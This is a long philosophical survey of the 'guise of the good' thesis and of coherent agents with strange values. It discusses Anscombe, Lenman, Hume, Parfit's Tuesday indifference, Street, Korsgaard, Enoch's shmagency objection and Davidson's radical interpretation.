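*The guise of the good* is the general thesis that a person sees whatever she wants or intentionally does as good in some way. Orsi's *The Guise of the Good* traces it back to Plato and Aristotle, and says that its defenders take it to describe what desire and action essentially are, not merely how most people behave. Tenenbaum's *Guise of the Good* (2013) adds that "good" here doesn't mean "morally good". The thesis therefore also covers a burglar who wants a necklace because it will pay his rent.

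Joseph Raz, one of the thesis's best-known recent defenders, argued for it from the nature of reasons. When we act intentionally, we normally act for reasons as we see them. A reason for an action is a fact that shows there is some good in it. So a person who acts for a reason believes there is some good in what she is doing. Raz gave the example of someone who drinks coffee for the love of Sophocles. We know what coffee is and why people love Sophocles, but that love doesn't explain the coffee until we learn, say, that the person is trying to stay awake to finish *Antigone*.

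Raz described the thesis as a "keystone" that joins the theory of value to the theories of rationality and intentional action. That role would be a good reason to hope the thesis is true, but the argument for it depends on the premise that reasons are facts about what is good. A subjectivist will reply that facts give us reasons only because of what we already want.

### Knowing what someone wants and knowing why

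Lenman thinks Anscombe's example gets much of its force from grammar. We usually say what we want by naming a thing, and our listeners work out what we want to do with it. A man who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, but if he says it on a river bank holding a rod, he wants to catch one. Listeners can easily tell which he means because they know what people typically want from fish. They have no such knowledge about saucers of mud, so "I want a saucer of mud" leaves them with no idea what would satisfy the speaker. Anscombe herself complains that if such a man insists on having the thing, we want to know what "having" it amounts to.

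Lenman advises anyone with a strange desire to spell it out. The man who wants a saucer of mud should say that he desires that somebody bring him one and place it in his hands. Lenman says we may then conclude that he is weird, precisely because we know exactly what he wants. Tenenbaum makes the same grammatical point, that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so we should be no more surprised that nobody can want one than that nobody can believe one.

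Lenman concludes that Anscombe has confused two kinds of intelligibility. A want has *intelligible content* if we can tell what the person wants, and an *intelligible point* if we can see why he might want it. Once the man has spelled out his wish, it has intelligible content, even if we can see no point in it. Lenman thinks Anscombe's talk of nonsense and babbling commits her to denying this. He accepts that most of what people want has some feature that others can recognise as desirable. But he thinks we call such features desirable because people steadily like and want things that have them. In his phrase, desirability characterisations may be the "children rather than the parents" of our habits of desiring.

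An Anscombean could first reply that Lenman takes the word "nonsense" too literally. When Anscombe discusses the answer "no particular reason", she says that if it makes no sense, that is because we can't understand the man who gives it, not because the language excludes his words. If she means the same about the mud, she could accept Lenman's distinction. But she also says that "I merely want this", with nothing added, deprives the word "want" of sense, which sounds more like the view Lenman attacks.

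Anscombe has a better answer in another example. A man says he wants a pin, though not for anything. We give him one, and he thanks us, puts it down and forgets about it. It isn't clear that he wanted a pin at all. He may have wanted to see whether we would take the trouble to fetch one. Lenman's advice doesn't fully solve this problem, because even if the proposition that somebody gives the man a pin is clear, we still need to know what makes his attitude to it one of *wanting*.

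But behaviour could settle that question. If the man with the mud searches for it, guards it and is upset when it dries out, we have every reason to say he wants it. Anscombe could reply that he now sees it as a possession, and that owning things is a recognisable good, but this stretches the notion of a possession. The man with the pebbles counts them and feels guilty when he loses one, and he might do this while thinking there is nothing good about owning them. Hare had already said that refusing to call this "wanting" would not change the man's attitude. Lenman seems right that a wish can have intelligible content without an intelligible point.

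### Whether a pattern of desires can supply a reason

This concession doesn't weaken Quinn's argument, because Quinn accepts that the radio man is in a real state with a clear content. He denies only that the state gives the man a reason. Lenman replies that nobody will understand reasons by examining a single desire in isolation.

He illustrates this by filling in the story. A man wants to turn on the radio because he believes he will enjoy the music. He wants to do things that lead to later pleasure. He knows he may come to regret a joyless life, and he wants to avoid that. He has also noticed that people don't much like those who never have fun, and he wants to be liked. Each addition is another desire or a belief about how to satisfy one, but by the end the man no longer seems to lack a reason.

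On this view, reasons are what a rich and stable pattern of desires looks like to the person who has it. Lenman thinks that a creature would probably never form the idea of a reason if it had only one desire, such as to go on eating plankton, or if its desires changed from moment to moment. The radio man is like these creatures, since nothing else he wants connects with his disposition. So his case refutes only a crude form of subjectivism.

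This is a strong reply to the fifth step of Quinn's argument. Lenman can grant that a bare disposition gives nobody a reason, and still deny that what must be added is seeing something good in what we want. Many desires together might give us a reason even if one alone can't. But Lenman's additions are pleasure, freedom from regret, and other people's affection, and we can already see the point of all of these. An Anscombean will suspect that these goods provide the reason, and that the number of desires has little to do with it.

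We could test this by making the additions as strange as the original. Suppose the radio man also wants to go on being someone who turns on radios. He regrets the days when he didn't pass one, chooses friends who share the habit and teaches it to his children, but he still sees nothing good in any of it. Yao thinks that additions like these make matters worse. She says that Michael Smith's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint becomes more baffling if the man also identifies with his yen. She also quotes Niko Kolodny, who considers a sudden urge to help a random pupil in his daughter's class. He says that more urges and emotions about the pupil, if equally groundless, would only make his state of mind "more alarming".

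Lenman could say that someone can be alarming and still have reasons, and that we are reporting our own surprise. The example doesn't refute him, but he has to accept that if patterns of desire are enough for reasons, a sufficiently organised enthusiast for turning on silent radios has reasons as good as a music lover's. Philosophers who imagine coherent eccentrics accept this willingly.

### Wanting something because it is bad

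Critics of the guise of the good usually attack it with counterexamples. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that philosophers who accept it have ignored what people are like. In a foul or desperate mood, someone may want to smash a thing because he or somebody else treasures it. Augustine said that he stole pears when he was young with no motive except wickedness itself. In 1992 David Velleman used the example of Satan, who seems to be a coherent character even though he wants what is bad because it is bad.

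Stocker also described people with depression who know that something is good but can't bring themselves to care. Such cases are a problem only for the view that seeing something as good guarantees wanting it. The guise of the good, as Orsi states it, is the converse claim that wanting something requires seeing it as good.

Anscombe had already considered Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good". We can ask him what is good about evil, and he might answer that goodness is slavish and that choosing evil keeps his will free. Freedom is a recognisable good, so we can understand him. Velleman objected that this makes Satan "sappy", because he then pursues the good like everybody else. The objection is fair about Satan as most readers imagine him, but it is less clear that anyone can imagine a Satan who wants evil while seeing nothing in it, not even defiance or the pleasure of spoiling things.

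Gary Watson gives a different kind of example. A squash player who has just lost feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he doesn't believe at all that this would be good. Tenenbaum replies that a desire may be more like an appearance than a belief about what is good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other even when we know they are the same length. Similarly, hitting his opponent may briefly look good to the player even though he knows it isn't.

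These replies save the thesis but risk making it trivial. If a defender can always find an appearance of good behind a desire, the critic will ask what could count against the thesis. Tenenbaum presents this objection as a dilemma. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure, the thesis is false, because people plainly aim at other things too. If it only means "whatever people aim at", the thesis is trivial. He thinks a defender can find a position in between. Anscombe's list of forms of good looks like one, since it has many entries but leaves out having eleven letters on a label.

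Tenenbaum doubts that examples will settle the dispute without further argument, and Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, agrees that trading them leads to stalemate. Oderberg proposes to start from a general account of goodness, on which the good of any living thing consists in fulfilling its natural tendencies, and human beings naturally tend towards knowledge and friendship as well as food. He thinks the guise of the good then follows almost automatically. But a reader must first accept a great deal about natures, and anyone who doubted that Foot's facts about wolves could guide a wolf will have the same doubt about natural tendencies.

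### Kicking the door

Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) describes less dramatic cases that cause trouble for the view that wanting something requires seeing a point in it. These are things people do on purpose in the grip of an emotion, but not for any further reason. For example, someone who hates a rival scratches out the eyes in her photograph. People also kick doors that won't open, or jump for joy.

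A defender could say that the woman with the photograph has a hidden purpose, such as hurting her rival or relieving her own feelings. But she doesn't believe that she is hurting her rival, and people who do this are usually thinking about their enemy, not their own peace of mind. Platts, who discusses a lonely husband kissing his wife's photograph before he goes to sleep, notes that whenever it is easy to say what good such an action would do, it is hard to make sense of the beliefs we then have to attribute to the person.

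Anscombe could class these actions with doodling, as things people do without a further reason. Tenenbaum reports that Raz also narrowed his version of the thesis to normal cases. This is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from the saucer of mud. We understand the husband at once. If we can do so without finding any good he sees in kissing a photograph, then our failure to understand the man who wants the mud can't just be a failure to find the good he sees in it.

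### Setiya's doubts

Kieran Setiya makes a more general objection to the guise of the good. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to serve a customer because the customer supports a rival football team. It can be true both that this is why he refuses and that it gives him no reason to think refusing is good in any way. Setiya asks why the shopkeeper couldn't believe both truths about himself. If he can, he can act because of something he doesn't take to show any good in his action.

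Tenenbaum replies that two statements can both be true of a person even though she can't believe both. It may be raining without my believing it, but I can't sensibly think "It's raining and I don't believe it's raining." This reveals a gap in Setiya's argument, but it doesn't show that the shopkeeper's case is like the rain case. "I'm refusing because he supports United, and I know there's nothing good about it" sounds like an embarrassed confession, whereas the remark about the rain sounds like a mistake. A defender would do better to say, as with the squash player, that refusing looks good to the shopkeeper although he knows it isn't.

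Setiya also doubts that seeing an action as good is enough to make sense of it. Boswell gives a real example. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of it. This seemed to make perfect sense, so he did. The car stopped in time, but when the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea. About 25 years later, he still didn't understand it.

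Kneeling seemed to Dave to be the thing to do, yet it made no sense to him. Boswell concedes this much to Setiya, but replies that the agent must see some *specific* good in the action. This fits Anscombe's point that "it's good" is not yet a desirability characterisation. Boswell also uses the example against philosophers who think that a desire presents its object as good without representing anything good *about* it. Dave had something like that, and kneeling still made no sense to him.

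### Motives we can resent

Yao gives a different account of what is wrong with the man who wants mud. She starts from the fact that we resent a man who wants to humiliate his colleague and admire one who wants to help her. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she calls these responses *reactive attitudes*, which we take towards people we treat as fellow agents. When we can't understand a person's motive at all, these attitudes tend to lapse. We may pity, fear or try to manage the person, but we don't hold the motive against them.

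This gives Yao an answer to Lenman. She agrees that a man can put his wish for mud into a clear proposition. So can someone with a compulsion, who might say that she wants to wash her hands seven more times. The proposition lets us predict what will happen next, but it doesn't help us respond to the motive as we respond to cruelty or kindness. Yao is interested in the mental states that we can treat as expressions of a person's agency, though she doesn't deny that others can move people.

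It also gives her an objection to purely formal versions of the guise of the good. Learning that the man sees having the mud as good in itself doesn't help us understand why he wants it. He has to see in it something that a human being could plausibly take to be good. So the thesis must restrict the content of desires, though some of its recent defenders have denied this.

Yao then argues that the guise of the good draws the line in the wrong place. If we ask a child why she wants a particular stone, she might answer, "Because it's so shiny!" We understand her immediately, without supposing that she thinks shininess is good. Adults are drawn to charming people and learn with experience to tell real charm from flattery, but they may never conclude that charm is good for anyone. Yao thinks we can respond to a motive as long as its object is *naturally attractive*, meaning that the person is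 drawn to some quality in it that human beings can find attractive. She calls things with no such quality *adesirable*, to distinguish them from things that are undesirable because they are bad. Her examples include drinking cans of paint and rubbing one's face along the north-east sides of buildings.

She takes the idea from Aristotle, who described some desires as beastly and called them "less grave than vice, but more frightening". His examples range from ripping a child from the womb to plucking out one's hair and eating dirt, so he can't have been ranking them by how wicked they are.

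Yao's proposal deals well with the cases that were difficult for Anscombe. Spoiling something precious obviously attracts a person in a rage, and kissing a photograph obviously attracts someone who misses his wife, whether or not either of them sees any good in it. The proposal also explains why wanting the mud seems so different from having an unusual hobby. But it makes the limit on what can be wanted a fact about human beings rather than about wanting as such. Hare could accept that, since he allowed that there might be true generalisations about what people want.

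Our reactions are also an uncertain guide. Platts's outsider would once have found the ritual with the bones incomprehensible, but he would have done the people who performed it an injustice if he had stopped treating them as fellow agents. We can also resent what a man does without understanding why he wants to do it. If the man with the pebbles takes one from his neighbour's garden to make up his number, she can resent him because he knew it was hers, even though she may find his motive unfathomable.

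## Coherent agents with strange values: Hume, Parfit and Street

A person whose motives baffle everybody may still reason well. The man with the pebbles has no false beliefs, takes sensible steps to get what he wants, and has no other aims that the pebbles interfere with. To show that he is irrational and not just strange, a critic has to find a fault in his thinking. Hume argued that desires can't have such faults. The American philosopher Sharon Street has defended a similar view by describing agents whose strange values are consistent with one another.

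### Hume's scratched finger

Hume made the claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, twelve years before he wrote about the man who exercises for his health. In his view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Nor would he go against reason by choosing his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or by preferring what he admits is a lesser good to a greater one.

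Hume argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that an idea is true or false because it agrees or disagrees with the thing it represents. A passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, doesn't represent anything. He says that his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. So a passion can't conflict with the truth. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on believing in something that doesn't exist, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there, or when someone acting on it chooses means that won't work. But even then, he thinks the fault is in the judgement and not in the passion.

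Hume's comparison of anger with height is unconvincing, because people are angry at someone or about something, but his argument doesn't really need it. A desire for the world to end is about the world, but it isn't a belief that the world is ending, so it isn't false if the world carries on. Someone can reject Hume's theory of the passions and still agree that a desire can't be false.

Hume didn't expect to meet anyone who would trade the world for his finger. Earlier in the *Treatise* he stresses how regular human motives are. He thinks we would no more believe a traveller who reported finding people exactly like the citizens of Plato's republic than one who described a northern country where fruit ripens in winter. So human nature limits what people are likely to want, even if reason doesn't. Hume can also explain why we are tempted to call a preference unreasonable. Some passions, such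 as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. A reader who recoils from trading the world for a finger may be feeling one of these passions rather than noticing an error.

### Williams on where deliberation starts

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave Hume's view its best-known modern form in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). An internal reason is one that a person could reach by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. An external reason would apply to him whatever his motives were, and Williams doubted that any existed.

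Williams's account of deliberation is much richer than Hume's. It starts from what he calls a person's subjective motivational set, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as desires. Deliberation can correct mistakes. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to drink the mixture, though he thinks he has. Deliberation can also create new desires and remove existing ones. A woman who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one, and when she pictures the party she was looking forward to, she may find that she doesn't want to go. But at every stage she relies on something she already cares about.

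Williams uses an example from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that, however proud the family are of their history, Owen has no reason to enlist if sound deliberation from his present motives could not lead him to do so.

As Kogelmann explains, Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain what somebody does, and that an external reason can't. The family's history can't by itself make Owen enlist. If he came to believe that it gave him a reason, that belief might lead him to enlist, but Williams asks what he would then be believing. McDowell replied that Owen might come to see the point of military honour through something more like conversion than deliberation, and might then be seeing something that had been true all along. Williams's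 argument doesn't clearly rule this out, but it does challenge Owen's family to say what they are telling him, beyond that they would like him to enlist.

Williams places no limit on what a person's motivational set can contain. If a man wants an odd number of pebbles on his sill and there are six, he has a reason to remove one. The set also includes things people care about deeply, so Williams isn't committed to the crude view that Quinn attacked with his example of the man who turns on radios.

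Williams also denied that wanting something amounts to thinking it good. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* discusses a 1985 passage in which Williams says that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". Calling something good suggests a perspective, however hazy, from which other agents could also acknowledge it as good, whereas a person can have a purpose without suggesting this. Williams therefore agrees with Foot to some extent about the word "good". But he also thinks one of a person's desires can *matter* to him in a way the others don't, and he doesn't say this depends on anyone else's acknowledgement. If it doesn't, the man could stop calling his pebbles good and still care about them just as much.

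### Grass, starvation and Caligula

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, described a milder eccentric in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says we would be surprised to meet him and would look for other explanations, such as a fear of people, developed early in life, that leads him to count grass to avoid them. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no practical way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good.

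This is a smaller concession than it looks, because the man enjoys counting, and enjoyment is a familiar reason for doing something, even something odd. Hume thought it absurd to ask why somebody wants pleasure, and Anscombe would accept "I enjoy it" as a good answer to why the man counts.

Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, described someone whose aims are harder to sympathise with. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he imagines an anorexic woman who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. She sees herself accurately, knows what starvation will do to her, and still prefers to starve after thinking it all over vividly. Most people with anorexia are different, since they may misjudge their own size or want desperately to be well. Gibbard thinks we can call her irrational, but not because she has contradicted herself. On his theory, to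 call a choice rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and the rest of us don't accept her norms, which permit starving for the sake of her figure.

In a later discussion of Christine Korsgaard's work, Gibbard imagined a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no sympathy to suppress, he isn't trying to impress anyone, and he knows exactly how much his victims suffer. Street calls such agents *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Their values are bizarre but consistent, well informed and stable under reflection.

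### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that some patterns of desire are irrational even if they involve no false belief. But he is very tolerant of odd desires. He loves cold showers and others hate them, and he thinks neither preference is irrational. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". He even defends couples who leap off a precipice at the height of their ecstasy, because they may want their lives to end at the best point.

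Parfit thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible against desires about pleasures and pains. His main example is a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday, though during each Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows which will hurt more, and that he himself will suffer it. He doesn't think Tuesdays are special, since he knows they are only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit calls the man's indifference a "bare fact".

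Parfit concludes that this pattern of concern is irrational. The man prefers agony to mild pain simply because the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks that is no reason to prefer it. If so, Hume was wrong to think that a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a false judgement. However, Parfit uses "irrational" in a fairly weak sense, to mean only that a desire is open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

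Nobody is like this, so Parfit also describes more realistic people. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but ignores those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit doesn't think it is always irrational to care more about the near future or one's own community, as many people do. He objects to these two preferences because each draws an arbitrary line. In a 1995 interview, he compared Tuesday-indifference with the common habit of postponing an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. The pain will be no less severe for being later, and it will still be our own.

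Chappell (2007), in *examples of irrational desires*, says that the Tuesday man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike, so a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. If so, a critic could condemn the man by appealing only to coherence. But the man doesn't agree that the cases are alike, since one pain will be on a Tuesday and the other won't. To show that this difference doesn't matter, the critic has to say which differences do, and he can't work that out from consistency alone. Most parents treat a fever in their own child very differently from a fever in a child across town, and we don't usually call them incoherent.

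A critic could require a person's values to be simple and unified as well as consistent. The Tuesday man would do badly on that test, but Caligula would do extremely well, since he has one aim and makes no exceptions to it.

Parfit later argued more directly against all theories that base reasons on a person's desires. As Sobel sets out the argument in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, we have reasons now to avoid future agony, and desire-based theories can't account for this, so they are false. Sobel accepts the first premise. One way to resist the second is to say that the man's future desires count now, since on Tuesday he will badly want the operation to stop. But then the theory requires people to give weight to their future desires whether or not they care about them now. Hume wouldn't have accepted that requirement, because he thought it wasn't contrary to reason for someone to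 prefer what he acknowledged to be his own lesser good.

### Street's version of the Tuesday man

Street replied to Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) by describing the man's psychology in detail to see whether he still looked irrational. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports that Street distinguished two ways of understanding him.

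In the first version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to escape from the clinic. Street points out that such a man is in conflict with himself. This version fits Parfit's description, since Parfit's man cares about his pain in the normal way when it is Tuesday. But if his trouble is that he keeps defeating his own plans, he isn't an example of somebody *coherent* who is irrational.

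In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Some strange evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle in which he feels detached from pain on certain days, which happen to be Tuesdays. Suppose a dentist offers him a choice between an hour of drilling without an anaesthetic on Tuesday and a few minutes of soreness on Wednesday. He chooses Tuesday and doesn't dread it. When the drill reaches the nerve, he notices a sharp pain as he might notice a loud radio, and feels no urge to make it stop. On Wednesday he reacts to pain like anyone else, but he doesn't regret his choice. At no point does he want to reverse it.

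Indy is peculiar, but it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Chappell compares him with a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. We probably find Parfit's original example absurd partly because we imagine an ordinary man who dreads pain but has one silly preference about days of the week. That man would scream in the dentist's chair and wish he had chosen Wednesday. We have much less to object to in someone whose feelings fit his preference.

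Chappell argues that Street has changed the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his indifference depends on how he feels, not on what day it is. He prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is a fairly ordinary preference.

Chappell also says that Indy's pain on Tuesdays is a different experience from his pain on other days. This is less certain. *Passé Pains* discusses patients who feel pain but apparently don't mind it, one of whom said "Oh, pain, that hurts" and winced slightly. Perhaps their pain has lost its unpleasantness, but *Passé Pains* points out that what they say and do suggests they still feel that unpleasantness. Indy might be like them, but his detachment would still be what makes his choice look reasonable to us.

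To separate the two motives, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will first brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. Chappell thinks Indy no longer looks reasonable if he accepts this, but if he chooses Wednesday instead, he cares about his suffering on Tuesdays after all.

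Suppose someone chooses Tuesday. He spends the day in agony, begging for it to stop. The next morning the experimenters show him the calendar. He is relieved to learn it was only Tuesday and says he would make the same choice again. These details don't make him seem any more reasonable, so Chappell appears to be right that Indy doesn't vindicate indifference to Tuesdays as such. But it doesn't follow that the man made an error, since he knew how much it would hurt and whom it would hurt. When Parfit says the date is no reason, he is stating what Street denies, that some things can't be reasons for anyone.

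Street's method works better on Caligula. If we imagine an ordinary man who enjoys torture, we suspect that he is avoiding some thought about his victims, or that he would hate to be in their place. So we have to imagine someone who never felt pity, even as a child, and who wants nothing from other people except their pain. He already thinks about their feelings almost constantly, so he would be puzzled if we asked him to consider them. He is no less horrifying, but he seems less like a man who has overlooked something and more like a different sort of creature.

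### What Street concludes

Street's view, which she calls Humean constructivism, is that a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values together with the facts, even if she hasn't noticed all of them. A woman who values her friendships but is losing them through her drinking has a reason to stop, even if she hasn't admitted it. She holds that nothing matters independently of what anyone values, so if we had begun with very different values, different things would have mattered for us. Street calls this "the contingency of what matters" in the subtitle of her paper.

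Street asks more of people than Hume did. In her view, valuing something involves more than wanting it. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to catch a train, and knows that she must leave now to catch it, can't also judge that she has no reason at all to leave now. If she says she has no reason to leave, we should doubt that she really judges she has conclusive reason to catch the train. Valuing therefore has rules of its own, but they don't determine what anyone should value.

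Her view also differs from Hare's. Hare thought that people ultimately have to decide how to live, but neither Caligula nor a mother who loves her children has made such a decision. They find that they already value certain things, and work out what to do from there.

Street can say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, because we value other people's lives. She can also say that nearly everyone who starves herself has a reason to eat, because nearly all of them also value things that starvation destroys. But if Caligula asks why *he* should stop, then on Street's view nothing we could tell him would show that he has a reason to. Walden describes the dispute between Street and Korsgaard as partly about "practical reason as such", the generic capacity that anyone who acts for reasons must have. Street thinks that no particular value follows from having this capacity,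 and Korsgaard thinks that one does.

### Korsgaard on what agents must value

Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in the tradition of Kant, argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity. In outline:

1. A person who can reflect on her desires can't simply be pushed around by them. She has to decide whether a desire gives her a reason to act.
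2. She decides this by relying on some conception of herself that she values, such as being a doctor or somebody's friend. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She could give up most of these identities. But she needs to have some, because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons.
4. So when she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she is relying on the value of being a reflective being. Korsgaard calls this valuing her own humanity.
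5. Reasons are not private, since people can share them just as they share a language. So she must value humanity in other people too.

If this argument works, Caligula's values aren't coherent after all. He couldn't have a reason to torture anyone unless he valued his own humanity, and then he would have to value his victims' humanity too.

Williams had rejected a similar argument, which Orsi sets out. According to this argument, an agent who wants something must think it good. She needs freedom to get what she wants, so she must also think her own freedom good. Williams denied that she must think what she wants good. He also pointed out that regarding *my* freedom as a good doesn't commit me to thinking that my freedom is good, period, and only the latter would commit me to valuing anybody else's freedom. Korsgaard's argument has the same weakness at its last step. Caligula can value his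 power to choose because it lets him hurt people. He can recognise that his victims value theirs, which is why he takes it away from them. Reasons may be shareable only in the sense that other people can understand them, and other people can understand Caligula's reason for doing this.

### Whether someone could decline to be an agent

Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism. Enoch (2011) writes in *Shmagency revisited* that constitutivists hope to ground norms in standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. Someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess at all, even badly. Constitutivists think agency also has rules that one must follow to be an agent, and that nobody can avoid being an agent.

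David Enoch attacked this approach in *Agency, shmagency* (2006), and Ferrero quotes his objection at length in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. Enoch imagines someone who accepts that an agent must aim to constitute himself this way, but asks why he should be an agent. He would be "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim. Similarly, someone could move chess pieces around much as a chess player does without trying to checkmate anybody. The rules of chess wouldn't give him a reason to try, because they can't give him a reason to play chess.

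Ferrero replies that a person can stop playing chess and then consider whether to play again, but he can't stop being an agent to consider whether to be one. He would be asking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. This is true even of somebody considering suicide. She may end her agency for good, but she is still following its standards while she is deciding. So if the shmagent argues with us, he is already taking part in the practice he says he doesn't care about. Ferrero allows that there could be beings who really are indifferent to agency, but they wouldn't be asking us for reasons.

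This is a good reply to anyone who imagines the shmagent as an opponent in a debate, but it doesn't fully answer Enoch, who thinks that being unable to leave a game isn't a reason to try to win it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every afternoon can still ask why he should care about checkmate. He asks this from outside chess, and nobody can ask the corresponding question from outside agency, but an ordinary agent can ask it from inside. If we tell him only that he can't help following these standards, he may still wonder whether he should endorse them. Ferrero himself warns that there may be no guarantee that agency can validate itself.

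Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that constitutivists needn't show that there is any reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents. This seems right about what needs justifying. A man who had no reason to become a father can still have reasons to feed his daughter. But those reasons come from her needs, not from the definition of "father". A constitutivist still has to explain why the standards of agency give anyone reasons of this kind.

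### Form or content

Even if constitutivists can answer Enoch, the standards of agency may give no guidance on what to value. Ferrero deliberately leaves this question aside, but notes that critics such as Setiya think agency is too thin a basis for substantive principles. He describes an agent as someone who can shape her conduct in response to what she sees as reasons, and who can ask for and give reasons for what she and others do.

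The eccentrics all seem to meet this description. The man who counts grass plans his week around the best lawns. Indy gives the dentist a reason for choosing Tuesday. The woman who starves herself can explain each meal she refuses, and Caligula can criticise a torturer who lets a victim fall asleep. Korsgaard thinks agents must also act on general principles rather than on each passing impulse, and Caligula does that too. These standards exclude someone who abandons every plan as soon as he has made it, or who wants something but refuses, for no reason, to do the only thing that would achieve it. They fix only the form of a person's values. Of the arguments in this family, only one like Korsgaard's argument about humanity would also fix any of their content.

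The man with the pebbles is a harder case, because Ferrero's agents have to *give* reasons. He can say that he took a pebble away because there were six, but he can't say why the number should be odd. This doesn't disqualify him as an agent if agents may stop at any value they like, but it might if giving a reason means offering something a listener could recognise as a reason. Anscombe and Quinn had to argue for that requirement, and it doesn't follow from the idea of an agent alone.

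## Whether we could recognise values wholly unlike our own: Davidson and Lewis

Philosophers who imagine coherent eccentrics tell us what Caligula or the man with the pebbles wants. If we met such a person, we would have to work out what he wanted from what he did and said, perhaps in a language we didn't know. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can do this only with people who share many of our values. If he is right, we could never identify values wholly unlike our own. Davidson also concluded that nobody could have such values.

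### Interpreting a stranger

*Radical interpretation* is Davidson's term for working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour and circumstances alone. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he explains that the evidence can't include detailed information about what a speaker believes, so the interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time.

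Suppose a traveller hears a villager say "tolva" whenever it rains. If the villager believes it is raining, "tolva" probably means it is raining. But it could mean the sun is shining, if he somehow mistakes rain for sunshine. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, by which interpreters should assume that other people are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings, by the interpreter's own standards. The traveller should start by assuming that the villager can tell when it is raining. She can revise this assumption if it doesn't fit the other things he says.

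Desires add another unknown, because we can't work out a person's beliefs from her choices unless we know something about what she wants. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of a climber who wants to see into the next valley. She can climb an easy mountain, K1, which may or may not give her the view, or a harder one, K2, which certainly will. Suppose that seeing the valley from K1 is worth 1 to her, climbing K2 is worth ½, and climbing K1 without seeing the valley is worth 0. If she chooses K1, she must think that her chance of a view from there is better than ½. But if K2 were worth 0.9 to her and she still chose K1, she would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of the view.

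Davidson proposes that an interpreter begin with which sentences a speaker would rather have true, since she may be able to tell this before she knows what the sentences mean. With enough of these preferences, he thinks, she could find the expression for "not both", estimate how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and wants it to be true, and then connect sentences with events such as rain. Davidson wants to show how a person's beliefs, desires and meanings have to fit together if anyone is to understand him, not to describe how people learn a language.

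### From shared beliefs to shared values

Davidson extended the argument to values in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995). Put together, it goes roughly as follows:

1. To know what someone values, we have to know what his attitudes are about.
2. What an attitude is about depends on how it fits with his other attitudes and on what in the world causes it.
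3. To see how his attitudes fit together, an interpreter must use her own standards of consistency and evidence, since she has no others.
4. To identify what causes his attitudes, she must pick out things that they both respond to, and assume that his responses are basically like hers.
5. This applies to desires as well as beliefs. She must match his values with her own in enough cases to make sense of the differences.
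6. So anyone whose values we can identify shares many of ours.

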